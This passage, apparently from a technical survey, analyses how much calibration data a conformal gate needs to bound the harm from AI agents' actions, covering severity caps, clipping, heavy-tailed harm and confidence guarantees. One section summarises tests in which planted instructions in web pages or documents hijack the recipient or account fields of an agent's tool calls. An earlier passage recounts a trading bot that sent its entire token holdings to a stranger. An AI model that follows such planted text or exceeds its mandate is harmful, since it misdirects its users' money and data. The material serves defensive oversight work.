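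An operator could instead limit the worst harm directly, with a loss of 1 when an executed payment loses $500 and 0 otherwise. To keep the probability of that loss at or below 0.1%, the yes/no rule needs 1/0.001 − 1 = 999 cases, the same number as before. In general, limiting the probability of a harm of size B to α/B takes B/α − 1 cases. An operator who uses severity weighting therefore still has to observe many cases before trusting an agent that could cause a rare, severe harm.

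The direct limit needs less calibration data for smaller harms. Keeping losses of $50 or more to 1% of cases takes 99 calibration cases directly, but 999 through the severity-weighted budget when a payment can lose $500. The severity-weighted budget, however, covers every size of harm at once and is stronger than a collection of separate limits. Suppose an operator limited the probability of a loss of c or more to α/c for every c from $0.50 to $500. Losses that reached all of those limits would average α(1 + ln(B/α)), or about $3.95, nearly eight times the budget.

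These counts are for a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets. As *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out, a guarantee that holds with high probability for the operator's own calibration set typically takes more data. To be 95% confident that a harm has a probability of at most 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 cases in which that harm never occurs.

### Limits that something enforces

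The most direct way to need less data is to make large harms impossible. An operator who lowers the payment limit from $50,000 to $500 needs a hundredth as many calibration cases, and can still refer larger payments to a person for a decision.

Payment companies have started to build such limits into the credentials that agents use. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a system in which an agent asks to spend from its owner's wallet, the owner approves, and the agent receives a one-time card or a token. The credential can specify a maximum amount, a currency and a named merchant. The tokens described in Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* also expire. When Stripe published the first of these pages, the owner had to review every request, so a calibrated gate would have had no decisions to make. The company planned to let people set spending limits.

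An enforced limit holds even when the agent misreads an instruction or follows a fraudulent one, as long as the agent cannot raise the limit itself. But a $500 payment limit does not cap the total harm if paying the wrong supplier also cuts off a delivery or reveals bank details. The operator has to add a maximum for those harms or leave them out of the severity score and say so.

The limit must also apply to the same unit as the loss. Suppose an operator calibrates on runs of 20 payments, with a budget of $10 per run. If the only limit is $500 per payment, a run can lose $10,000, and the rule needs 999 runs, or 19,980 payments. A credential that limits the whole run to $500 reduces this to 49 runs, or 980 payments.

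### Natural and legal maximums

Even if nothing enforces a limit, the loss from an action may still have a maximum, such as the balance of an account. For a data leak, the maximum might be the number of records times a cost per record. These maximums are often too large to be useful. A database of a million customers at $2 a record gives a cap of $2 million, and a budget of $0.50 then requires about four million calibration cases.

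A natural maximum can also grow after the operator has measured it. In February 2026, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, OpenAI employee Nik Pash gave a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 and told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a token with the bot's name and gave the bot 5% of the supply. When a social-media user asked the bot for a small sum for medical treatment, it sent all of its tokens instead. ForkLog valued them at about $250,000, while the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. A cap equal to the original deposit would have been too low by a factor of five to nine.

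A legal maximum, such as a clause that limits damages, caps what the operator has to pay. The customer can lose more than that, so the maximum suits a budget for the operator's own costs but not one for harm to others.

### The largest loss on record

Without an enforced or natural maximum, an operator may use the largest loss seen so far as the cap. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) does this for a battery that buys and sells electricity. A setting λ between 0 and 1 scales every trade, and the loss scales with it. The cap is 100λ because no full-size trade in the training and validation data lost more than 100. Tail risk stayed within its limits in the paper's tests, but the theorem requires a cap that no loss can exceed, and past data cannot establish one.

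If cases are exchangeable and no two losses are equal, the next loss exceeds all n previous losses with probability 1/(n + 1). That probability is small, but the previous losses don't show how large the excess could be. Suppose one payment in 1,000 loses $50,000, and no other error costs more than $500. A log of 999 independent payments has a 37% chance of containing no $50,000 loss, in which case the operator would set B at $500 or less. If the gate executes the payments that lose $50,000, the true expected harm is at least $50 per payment, a hundred times the budget.

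### Clipping

Clipping replaces each severity W with the smaller of W and B, so the cap holds by definition. Statisticians often do this to keep an algorithm stable. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026), a method for predicting a sequence as it unfolds, divides each loss by a chosen scale and caps the result at 1, because a single extreme loss could otherwise dominate the learned weights. Its guarantee covers the clipped losses.

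Clipping severities at B makes a loss of 100B count the same as a loss of B, so a harm budget then limits the average clipped loss rather than the true expected harm. Suppose an operator clips severities at $500. A gate that lets through one $500 loss in every 1,000 payments has an average clipped loss of $0.50 per payment, and so does a gate that lets through one $50,000 loss in every 1,000. Their true expected harms are $0.50 and $50 per payment.

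For an executed action, W equals min(W, B) plus the excess max(W − B, 0). The rule limits the average of the clipped part but not the average excess. By Markov's inequality, it still keeps the probability of a harm of B or more at or below α/B, so the operator has a limit on how often such harms occur but not on how bad they are. Clipping can be sensible if the operator states it openly and handles the excess by other means, such as insurance. When harm has no true maximum, a case covered in a later section, any finite B involves clipping.

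### Caps that vary with the threshold

The usual rule adds the full severity cap B at every threshold, even though a strict threshold may make large losses impossible. Yeh and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the cap rises with the threshold, as long as no loss at any threshold can exceed that threshold's cap.

The payments operator can use this to set the spending limit from data. Suppose the gate executes a payment only if its danger score is at most τ and its amount is at most $50,000 × τ, with τ chosen from a fixed list. If the loss on a payment cannot exceed its amount, the cap at τ is $50,000 × τ. With a budget of $0.50 and 999 harmless calibration cases, the rule allows τ = 0.01, a spending limit of $500. With 1,999 harmless cases, it allows τ = 0.02, a limit of $1,000. Each further harmless case raises the limit by $0.50, and observed harm lowers it.

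Bai and Ramdas measured the gain from varying caps in their image-classification test with 50 calibration cases. The system answers with all 100 possible labels, a group of five related labels, or a single label. The full list has a loss of 0, and a wrong answer has a loss of 0.5 or 1. In one version, the system chooses among the three kinds of answer at random, with the same probabilities for every image, so its worst-case expected loss is small if it rarely gives specific answers. In the other, it gives more specific answers when the classifier is more confident about the image. The table shows the average number of labels per answer, where fewer is better.

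| Target loss | Same mixture, fixed cap | Same mixture, varying cap | By confidence, fixed or varying cap | By confidence, after 500 rounds of refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.5 | 78.0 | 55.1 | 51.6 |
| 0.05 | 61.8 | 45.6 | 33.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.10 | 15.5 | 10.7 | 19.4 | 17.0 |

The gain is largest for targets just above the floor. With 50 cases, no target below 1/51, or 0.0196, can pass. At a target of 0.02, the allowed total is 1.02, and a fixed cap takes up 1 of that for the unseen case. Only 0.02 is left for observed errors, so the system gives the full list almost every time.

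When answers depend on confidence, a varying cap makes no difference, because the classifier could be confident and wrong at any threshold above zero, so the worst possible loss is already 1. An ordinary gate has the same problem, because an action of severity B could have the lowest danger score. The payments gate avoids this problem only because it can read the amount before it executes the payment.

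### Spending the unused budget

The last column of the table comes from 500 rounds of the refinement described earlier, which distributes the budget the original rule leaves unused. Bai and Ramdas derive the refinement from e-values, non-negative quantities with an expected value of at most 1. When a rule keeps the expected loss at or below α, the loss divided by α is an e-value, and an expected value below 1 means some of the budget is unused.

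The first 50 rounds produced at least 95% of the improvement, and all 500 rounds took between 3 and 140 milliseconds per image. The improvement was possible because the refined rule can choose at random between two kinds of answer, which lets the expected loss rise in small steps. The equivalent for a gate would be to execute a borderline action with some probability.

A gate that doesn't act at random needs the separate procedure that Bai and Ramdas give for losses that change in steps. The operator lists every possible calibration set in a fixed order and, for each one, raises the threshold as far as the unused budget allows. After one pass, no threshold in the list can go higher unless another goes lower. The list is manageable only with few calibration cases and few kinds of outcome. The paper's example has three entries, but with 999 cases and ten kinds of outcome, such as combinations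 of danger score and severity, the list would have about 3 × 10²¹.

### What no refinement can remove

Bai and Ramdas also prove an exact condition for a rule to be valid, which limits how far any rule can be refined. The condition concerns the total loss over any n + 1 cases when each in turn is treated as the unseen case and the others as the calibration set. A rule that ignores the order of its calibration cases keeps the expected loss at or below α for all exchangeable data if and only if this total never exceeds α(n + 1).

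When the test covers n harmless cases and one that could do harm, the harmless cases add nothing to the total. If the harmful case is the unseen one, the rule is calibrated on n harmless cases, and the loss it then allows can be at most α(n + 1). After 999 harmless payments, with a budget α of $0.50, no valid rule can expose the next payment to an expected loss of more than $500. An operator can comply by limiting payments to $500, or by executing payments of up to $50,000 with a probability of 1% and deferring the rest.

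Assuming that cases are independent draws from one source, instead of merely exchangeable, lowers the requirement somewhat. Consider a gate that executes everything if the calibration set contains no harm and defers everything otherwise. If a harm of size B occurs with probability p, the expected loss is

B × p × (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is largest when p = 1/(n + 1). The maximum is about 0.37 × B/(n + 1). With a $0.50 budget, 368 harmless cases are therefore enough for a $500 limit, and about 36,800 for a $50,000 limit. No rule that executes such payments after a harmless record can manage with fewer, because it would face the same expected loss. The gate pays for this saving by executing nothing if its calibration set contains even one harm, however small.

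## What the bound says about one deployment

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over draws of the calibration set, but an operator usually has only one set and one result. If a gate executes actions only when the calibration set contains no harm, whether the agent runs at all depends on which set the operator happened to draw.

### An average over calibration sets

Suppose n = 9,999, B = 10,000 and α = 1. The unseen case uses up the whole allowed total of 10,000, so a threshold passes only if none of the calibration actions it would execute cause harm. Suppose also that the danger score gives every action the same value, so the gate can only execute everything or defer everything. Two in every 10,000 of the agent's proposed actions would cause a catastrophe of severity 10,000, and the rest would cause no harm.

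If cases are independent, a calibration set contains no catastrophe with probability (1 − 0.0002)⁹⁹⁹⁹, or 13.5%. The gate then executes everything, and expected harm is 0.0002 × 10,000 = 2 per case, twice the budget. In the other 86.5% of calibration sets, the gate defers everything and does no harm. The average over all sets is 0.135 × 2 = 0.27, so the guarantee holds, although each operator's expected harm is either 0 or 2.

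| Catastrophes per 10,000 cases | Calibration sets that let the agent run | Expected harm when it runs | Average over all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 2 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5 | 0.03 |

A more dangerous agent gets through less often but does more harm when it does. The average harm stays low because each blocked agent contributes zero harm.

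Those zeros disappear if the operator refuses to accept a blocked agent. An operator who collects a fresh calibration set after each failure and stops at the first clean one will need about seven attempts on average. The agent then runs with an expected harm of 2, regardless of the earlier draws. The guarantee covers a threshold set from one calibration set, not from the best of several.

The result is similar if the useless score is a random number between 0 and 1 instead of a constant. The gate can then execute the actions that score below the lowest-scoring catastrophe in the calibration set. The average expected harm rises to 0.86, which is still within the budget, but 37% of calibration sets now give an expected harm above 1.

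A single deployment's expected loss is much closer to the average when losses are frequent and mild. In one test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a system labelled images with categories from a tree, and the loss was the distance from the true category. With 30,000 calibration images and a limit of 0.05, the mean loss over 1,000 random splits was 0.0499 and the standard deviation was 0.0011, so most splits landed within a few percent of the limit. In the catastrophe example, every calibration set gives an expected loss of either 0 or twice the limit.

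A company that calibrates thousands of gates separately, each on its own data, can reasonably care about the average. But *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital whose contract allows automatic checks to flag at most 5% of its assistant's released answers. The hospital can't pool its data with other hospitals, and a low average across hospitals would not excuse a breach at this one.

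### A guarantee for most calibration sets

The alternative is to require that expected harm stays within α for at least a stated share of calibration sets, such as 95%. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for this. Its opening example uses a severity-weighted loss for a system that lists possible diagnoses for a brain scan. Leaving out a stroke has a loss of 100, and leaving out "normal" has a loss of 0.1.

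For each threshold, the method computes an upper confidence bound, a number that exceeds the true expected harm in at least 95% of calibration sets. The gate uses the highest threshold for which this bound, and the bound at every stricter threshold, is below α. The proof needs only one of these bounds to be right, the one at the boundary threshold, where true expected harm equals α. If true expected harm at the gate's threshold exceeds α, that threshold lies above the boundary, so the bound at the boundary must have been below α. That bound was then too low, which happens in at most 5% of calibration sets. In the terms of *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), expected harm exceeds α only after a bad calibration set. The method assumes that cases are independent draws from one source, a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

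The number of calibration cases required depends on how much harm they contain. If they contain none, the operator needs enough cases that (1 − α/B)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which is 29,956 in the example, compared with 9,999 under the ordinary rule.

| Catastrophes among executed calibration cases | Cases needed, ordinary rule | Cases needed, 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 19,999 | about 47,400 |
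| 2 | 29,999 | about 63,000 |
| 10 | 109,999 | about 169,600 |

The stronger guarantee needs three times as much data when the record has no catastrophes, but only about one and a half times as much when it has ten. Raising the confidence to 99% with no catastrophes on record takes about 46,000 cases, because the number of cases grows only logarithmically as the guarantee's permitted failure rate shrinks.

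These figures assume a tight confidence bound. The table uses the exact binomial bound, which Bates and colleagues recommend for yes/no losses and which also works when severity is always 0 or B. The simplest textbook bound, Hoeffding's inequality, adds B√(ln 20 / 2n) to the observed average and would require about 150 million harmless cases in the example. For graded severities, Bates and colleagues recommend a bound that adapts to how much the losses vary.

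They also suggest that 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases are usually enough, with 10,000 for a limit of 0.001 on losses between 0 and 1. For rare yes/no harms, this is too few to meet their own criterion that the confidence bound be within 10% of the true value. At a true rate of 0.001, 10,000 cases contain ten harms on average. With ten harms observed, the exact 90% upper bound is about 15.4 per 10,000, more than 50% above the true rate.

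*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) describes a Bayesian version by Snell and Griffiths that connects the two guarantees. It repeatedly draws random weights, which sum to 1, for the n observed losses and one extra loss of B. A threshold passes if the weighted total is at most α in 95% of the draws. The ordinary rule requires only that the total average at most α across draws. With a clean calibration set, the share of draws with a total of at most α is 1 − (1 − α/B)ⁿ, which is 63% for 9,999 cases and 95% for 29,956. An operator who has just met the ordinary minimum can therefore be about 63% confident that expected harm is within the budget.

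More calibration data does not help if it comes from a different source than the cases in use. In Lou and Luo's tests of this situation, the Bayesian rule that ignored the difference missed its target more often as the calibration set grew, because the extra cases reduced the uncertainty around an incorrect estimate.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for a monotone loss, so its method can cover a gate whose deferrals also do harm. For each threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that expected loss exceeds α. The p-value is small when the calibration losses would be improbably low if that hypothesis were true. Testing 100 thresholds gives 100 chances of a false pass, so the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error probability among them. This raises the minimum number of clean cases in the example from about 30,000 to about 76,000.

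Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids this problem. The operator starts with the threshold most likely to be safe and continues in order until one fails. The order must not depend on the calibration data. The operator may then use any threshold that passed, including the one that completes the most work on the calibration data.

High-confidence guarantees are often out of reach for current language models. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit. The limits were 20% or lower, applied only to the answers the system chose to give, and had to hold with 90% confidence. The best of three confidence bounds certified 80 combinations and the weakest certified 51. The main obstacle was the models' error rate. If a model errs at rate μ and the limit is a smaller α, any method has to withhold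 at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the answers, even with a perfect confidence score. For an error rate of 24% and a limit of 10%, that is 15.6%.

### Guarantees that hold at every moment

A confidence bound derived for a fixed calibration set is not valid if the operator keeps adding cases, checks after each one, and opens the gate at the first good result. Khosravi and Huo's method allows continuous checking and changes to the model while it is in use.

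For each candidate threshold, the method keeps a score that starts at 1. After each answer that the threshold would release, the score rises a little if the answer passes an automatic check and falls if it fails. The changes are sized so that the score can't grow on average if the threshold breaks the limit. By Ville's inequality, the score of a threshold that breaks the limit has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the operator can allow a threshold as soon as its score reaches 20.

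The step size, which sets how much the score rises or falls after each case, matters a great deal when harm is rare. With the largest permitted step, a threshold with a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs the same 29,956 clean cases as before, but a single failure sets its score to zero permanently. Khosravi and Huo instead make the step proportional to the safety margin observed so far. With a clean record, the score then takes about 1,100 cases to reach 20 for their 5% limit, and about 300 million for a limit of 1 in 10,000. Neither figure includes the correction for testing several thresholds at once.

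The guarantee on actual errors also includes a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of released answers. After 10,000 answers the margin is on the order of 1%, which is tolerable when the limit is 5% but is a hundred times a limit of 1 in 10,000. Khosravi and Huo report that, in tests on 480 simulated deployments, their method was the only one of ten that kept its guarantee without refusing to release anything. Those tests used error limits and automatic checks, and did not cover rare severe harms.

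Continuous checking can detect that a guarantee can't be met, but it can't fix the problem. When Kotte moved calibrated thresholds to new datasets where the models erred more often than the limit allowed, 14 of 16 transfers exceeded the limit. A monitor valid at every moment certified none of the 16, although it released 65% to 97% of the answers on data where the limit could be met.

### Harm over many cases

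Even when expected harm per case is within the budget, a catastrophe can become likely over a long deployment. With B = 10,000 and α = 1, the budget allows a catastrophe in 1 of every 10,000 cases if nothing else causes harm. At that rate, with independent cases, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5% after 1,000 cases, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000.

An operator with the minimum amount of data has n + 1 = B/α, so the budget allows an expected N/(n + 1) catastrophes over the next N cases, whatever B and α are. An agent approved after 50 days of harmless work may therefore cause an average of one catastrophe every 50 days and stay within the budget. To keep the chance of any catastrophe in 10,000 cases down to 1%, the rate must be about one in a million, and certifying that rate takes about a million harmless cases.

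As with the steps of a run, correlation between failures doesn't change total expected harm, but it does change the chance of any harm and how much occurs at once. Suppose an agent handles 100 cases a day, and on one day in 10,000 a faulty update makes all 100 go wrong. Each case still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and expected harm over 100 days is still 10,000. The chance of any catastrophe in those 100 days falls to 1%, but a faulty update causes 100 of them.

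Correlation can also invalidate the calibration. Suppose the bad day comes once in 100 days, and the operator calibrates on 10,000 cases collected over 100 days. There is a 37% chance that the log contains no bad day. The gate then executes everything, with an expected harm of 100 per case on a new day. Averaged over all possible logs, expected harm is about 37, against a budget of 1. The 10,000 cases are not exchangeable with a case from a new day, because cases from the same day are correlated. Treating each day as a single calibration case restores exchangeability, but reduces the number of calibration cases to 100.

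### Separate limits for each severity level

A single harm budget also lets a few severe harms replace many small ones. Suppose an agent's expected harm of 1 consists of 0.9 from small mistakes and 0.1 from catastrophes, which happen once in 100,000 cases. If its developers fix most of the small mistakes and reduce the harm from them to 0.1, the next calibration can choose a higher threshold that brings expected harm back to 1. If small mistakes still contribute 0.1, catastrophes become nine times as frequent, which the operator may not have wanted.

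An operator can prevent it by giving each severity level its own limit. For each level, the loss is 1 if the gate executes an action that does harm of that level or worse, and 0 otherwise. The yes/no rule gives one threshold per level, and the gate uses the lowest, as in the earlier case of two limits. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in *Conformal Risk Control* that every limit then holds, for any number of levels.

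| Harm of at least this level | Tolerated rate | Harmful executions allowed in 9,999 calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 100 | 99 |
| Serious | 1 in 1,000 | 9 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |

The operator has to rank harms and choose a tolerable rate for each level, but doesn't have to decide how many mistyped messages equal an emptied account. Anyone with severity numbers can still use these limits to bound expected harm. With severities of 1, 100 and 10,000, expected harm is at most 1 × 0.01 + 99 × 0.001 + 9,900 × 0.0001, or about 1.1. A single expected-harm budget of 1.1 would be looser, since it would allow serious harms in 1.1% of cases, eleven times the rate in the table.

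Setting a separate limit for each severity level doesn't reduce the data needed for the worst harms. The floor of 1/(n + 1) applies to each level, so a catastrophe limit of 1 in 10,000 still requires at least 9,999 cases. If the danger score ranks catastrophes badly, the strictest limit can also block all of the agent's actions. An operator who has a different score for each level can set a threshold on each score and execute only the actions that pass every threshold.

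If the operator wants all the limits to hold together for 95% of calibration sets, a single shared threshold needs no extra correction. Each level has its own boundary threshold, and the gate breaks a limit only if its threshold is above the lowest boundary. That requires an error at the level with the lowest boundary, which has a probability of at most 5%. If each level has a different score, an error at any level could break a limit, so the 5% has to be divided among the levels.

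Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantile Risk Control* that a bound on average loss is not enough when the distribution of errors matters, so they bound the whole distribution of losses at once. One calibration set then gives a limit on the frequency of harms above every size, and operators don't have to fix the levels in advance. But for harms larger than any in the data, that limit can't fall much below 3/n at 95% confidence.

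### A test on tool calls

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, tested separate limits on the fields an agent fills in when it acts, such as the recipient of an email or the account for a payment. Text from a web page or document may contain planted instructions, so it can legitimately influence the body of an email but should never choose the recipient. Rahman and colleagues give each field a role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content. The loss is 1 if planted text changed a field against the user's wishes and the gate let it through.

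A field's role identifies where a change does most damage, though it is not a severity level. The role is also known before the gate acts, whereas the severity of an action is known only afterwards, if at all. The gate can therefore use a separate threshold and limit for each role, so a strict limit on recipients doesn't restrict the text of messages. Target fields made up about 12% of all fields in the tests, so a 1% limit on all fields together would allow violations in up to about 0.01/0.12, or 8%, of target fields.

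The tests replayed recorded runs of six language models on AgentDojo, which Yu and colleagues also used, and on InjecAgent, another collection of attacks. On InjecAgent, a gate that applied one threshold and a 10% limit to all fields kept the overall violation rate at 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

Rahman and colleagues tested four losses that share one threshold across all fields, including one that gives risky fields more weight, and aimed for violations in at most 1% of target fields. Each loss either exceeded that limit, with violations as high as 21.2%, or reduced the share of tasks completed, to as little as 0.4% for one model. Separate thresholds kept violations between 0.0% and 0.3%, with 9.4% to 14.9% of tasks completed. The danger score in this comparison was partly based on the attacker's own text, which a live gate would not have.

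With a score that a live gate could compute, successful attacks fell from 39.7% without a defence to 0%, but completed tasks fell from 35.1% to 9.9%. A simpler defence with a fixed threshold allowed 2.1% of attacks and completed 27.2% of tasks. The role-based method completed 25.2% of tasks when the gate restored suspicious fields to trusted values instead of rejecting the action. These are estimates from recorded runs, in which the agent could not change its plan after the gate intervened.

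Most of the gain came from separating the roles rather than from conformal calibration. When Rahman and colleagues kept the thresholds unchanged and tested them on eight new combinations of models and attacks, fixed thresholds for each role stayed within a 2% limit as reliably as calibrated ones. But when they reset the thresholds on data from the new conditions, the calibrated thresholds met the limit in 97.5% of tests, compared with 89.4% for the fixed ones.

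Splitting the data left the credential role with at most 22 calibration fields per split, so the lowest limit the rule could certify was far above 1%. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands, which made a 1% limit possible for the pool but not for credentials alone. All six models together had only about 91 credential fields, and certifying a 1% limit with 95% confidence takes about 300. These counts treat every field as independent, although fields from the same run may be related.

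The limits also depend on how common attacks are. In the tests, 85% to 94% of target fields were under attack. If attackers reached only 1% of target fields in real use, a 1% limit would hold even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues therefore also describe a version that calibrates only on attacked fields, so its limit doesn't change with the frequency of attacks. In that version, the n in 1/(n + 1) counts only attacked fields.

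## Heavy-tailed harm and harm without an upper limit

The calibration rule and all its refinements require a severity cap B. For some harms, nobody can confidently name a cap, and for others the cap is far above any harm a calibration set is likely to contain. How much trouble this causes depends on how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger.

### The share of the average in the tail

Severity is heavy-tailed when extreme values are frequent enough to account for a large share of the average, or to make it infinite. The standard model is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest harm has severity 1, a harm exceeds x with probability x^(−a), where a is the tail index. Harms ten times as large are 100 times as rare when a is 2, but only about 13 times as rare when a is 1.1. When a is above 1, the average harm is a/(a − 1), and the worst fraction q of harms accounts for a fraction q^(1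 − 1/a) of that average.

| Tail index | Average severity | Severity that 1 harm in 10,000 exceeds | Share of the average from those harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 464 | 4.6% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 4,329 | 43% |
| 1.01 | 101 | 9,129 | 91% |

Suppose an operator records 1,000 harms from a source with index 1.1. There is a 90% chance that this sample includes none of the worst 1 in 10,000 harms. Samples without those harms have an average severity of about 6.2, while the true average is 11. The other 10% of samples contain at least one very large harm, which can push the sample average far above 11.

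Clipping the severities doesn't remove the problem. Clipping at a million times the smallest harm lowers the average by less than one part in a million when the tail index is 2, but by 23% when it is 1.1.

When the tail index is 1 or below, the average severity is infinite. At an index of exactly 1, the average of severities clipped at a cap B is 1 + ln B, which is 7.9 for a cap of 1,000, 14.8 for a million and 21.7 for a billion. Each tenfold increase in the cap adds 2.3, so the average grows without limit.

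### Why every rule fails without a cap

If severity has no known cap, no calibration rule can keep expected harm within a budget for every possible source of cases unless it defers every case. This applies to any procedure that turns n labelled cases into a gate, including a randomized one.

For any such rule and any source of independent cases, let q be the probability that the gate, once calibrated on n cases from this source, executes the next one, and suppose q is above zero. Consider a second source that is identical except that each case's severity is changed to M with a tiny probability ε. The danger scores stay the same, so the gate cannot detect the altered cases.

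The calibration set contains no altered case with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. When that happens, it looks exactly like a set from the first source, so the gate behaves just as it did there. The next case is an altered one with probability ε, and the gate executes it with probability q. Expected harm on the second source is therefore at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ × ε × q × M.

None of the first three factors depends on M, so a large enough M makes the product exceed any budget. A rule valid for every source must therefore have q = 0 on all of them.

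With n = 9,999 calibration cases, a gate that executes a fraction q = 0.5 of actions and a budget of α = 1, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases breaks the budget if its severity M is above about 54,000. A harm that occurs once in a million cases needs a severity of about 2 million to break the budget, but the calibration set misses it 99% of the time. More data only raises the severity needed. At the harm frequency ε where this threshold is lowest, it is roughly 2.7 × (n + 1)α/q, so ten times as many calibration cases protect against harms about ten times as large.

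The validity condition of Bai and Ramdas leads to the same result. After a harmless record, a gate's maximum allowed probability of executing an action of severity M falls to zero as M grows.

Both sources in the argument can have a finite average severity, and even a maximum. Assuming that severity has a cap therefore doesn't help unless the operator knows its value. A known cap is useful even if it covers only one recognizable kind of action. For example, if the damage from the agent's read-only searches has a known limit, the gate can calibrate on those searches and defer all other actions.

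The average harm in a growing record converges to the true average for every source whose average is finite. But the number of cases needed for an accurate estimate depends on the source, and no fixed number is enough for all of them. The usual confidence interval, the sample average plus or minus two standard errors, can be badly wrong. When a record contains no harm, the interval runs from zero to zero, even if the agent could later cause severe harm.

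*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024), on simulating random systems to estimate their behaviour, makes the same point with a single event. It gives an event of probability τ the value v/τ, which adds v to the average however small τ is. With τ at one in a million and v = 100, the event has a value of 100 million, and a simulation of 10,000 runs will miss it 99% of the time. No number of runs can rule out such an event. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), on monitoring a model's average loss in use, assumes bounded losses for this reason.

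### The theorem of Bahadur and Savage

In *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, Bahadur and Savage (1956) showed that a sample gives no usable information about the mean if the family of possible distributions has three properties: every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members also belongs to the family. For such a family, a test of a hypothesized mean with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects a wrong value at most 5% of the time, however large the sample and however far that value is from the true mean.

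*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) works through the theorem's corollaries. A confidence set that contains the true mean at least 95% of the time must also contain any other number at least 95% of the time. The sample also cannot be used to bound the error of any estimate of the mean. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the theorem to explain why, without assumptions about the data, guarantees for an average make sense only for bounded outcomes.

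Severities are never negative, so their means can't cover every real number. Only the half of the argument about upper bounds carries over, which is the half that matters for safety. Bates and colleagues state that, for non-negative losses, any 95% upper confidence bound on the mean that is valid for every distribution with a finite mean is infinite at least 95% of the time.

Mixing also proves this. For any number m, we can mix a harm of size m/ε into the source with probability ε. The new average is at least m, so a valid bound must be at least m in 95% of samples from the mixture. As ε shrinks, samples from the mixture become almost indistinguishable from samples from the original source, so the bound must be at least m in 95% of the original samples too. Since this holds for every m, the bound is infinite in those samples, even if the original source never does any harm.

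This result concerns guarantees that hold for most calibration sets. Guarantees that hold on average also fail without an assumption, but in a different way. A guarantee for 95% of calibration sets still allows the gate to execute in the other 5%, so an operator could satisfy it by ignoring the data, executing everything with probability 5% and deferring everything otherwise. The average guarantee rules out even this, because when harm has no upper limit, a 5% chance of executing can push the expected harm above any bound.

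Data can show that an agent is too dangerous even when harm has no upper limit. If the agent's expected harm is within its budget α, then by Markov's inequality its average harm over a record of cases reaches 20α with a probability of at most 5%. A record that bad is therefore evidence that the agent exceeds its budget. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests that assume only non-negative observations and a constraint on the mean. But the paper notes that the classical upper bounds on a mean all need a further assumption, such as a cap, a known variance or a condition on the tail.

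### What a moment assumption buys

The weakest assumption commonly used in place of a cap on severity W is that, for some p above 1, its p-th moment (the average of W^p) is at most v^p, where v has the same units as severity. For p = 2, this limits the average squared severity. A harm can then be of any size, as long as large harms are rare enough.

An operator can use the assumption by clipping severities at B, calibrating on the clipped values and adding a charge for the part cut off. If W is above B, then W/B is above 1, so W is at most W × (W/B)^(p−1), which equals W^p/B^(p−1). Averaging over all cases gives

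E[max(W − B, 0)] ≤ v^p / B^(p−1).

If the rule limits expected clipped harm to α′, expected harm is therefore at most α′ + v^p/B^(p−1). A low B makes the charge for the clipped part large, and a high B makes the charge for the unseen case large. With a harmless record, the smallest total budget that can pass is

B/(n + 1) + v^p/B^(p−1),

and the B that minimizes it is v × ((p − 1)(n + 1))^(1/p). The minimum is proportional to v × (n + 1)^(−(p−1)/p), so it shrinks slowly when p is close to 1.

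| Moment assumed finite (p) | Smallest budget with 9,999 harmless cases | Extra data needed to halve it | Harmless cases needed for a budget of 0.1v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02v | 4 times | about 400 |
| 1.5 | 0.09v | 8 times | about 6,750 |
| 1.2 | 0.34v | 64 times | about 15 million |
| 1.1 | 0.59v | 2,048 times | about 2.9 trillion |

A Pareto severity with index 1.1 has a finite p-th moment only for p below 1.1, so its convergence is slightly slower than in the last row.

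No method that relies only on the moment assumption can improve this rate. A harm of size v × n^(1/p) that occurs with probability 1/n satisfies the assumption exactly and adds v × n^(−(p−1)/p) to the average, but it is absent from a record of n cases about 37% of the time. The method therefore has to allow for such a harm even when it is absent from the record.

The moment assumption limits average harm before any data arrive. If p = 2 and v = 10, the average of W can't exceed 10, so a budget of 10 needs no calibration. A budget of 1 needs 399 harmless cases, with severities clipped at 200. If the operator had assumed only a cap of 10,000, the same budget would have needed 9,999 cases. The smaller sample depends on a much stronger belief about catastrophes. By Markov's inequality applied to W², a second moment of at most 100 means that harms of 10,000 or more occur in at most one case in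 a million, a hundred times rarer than a budget of 1 would require.

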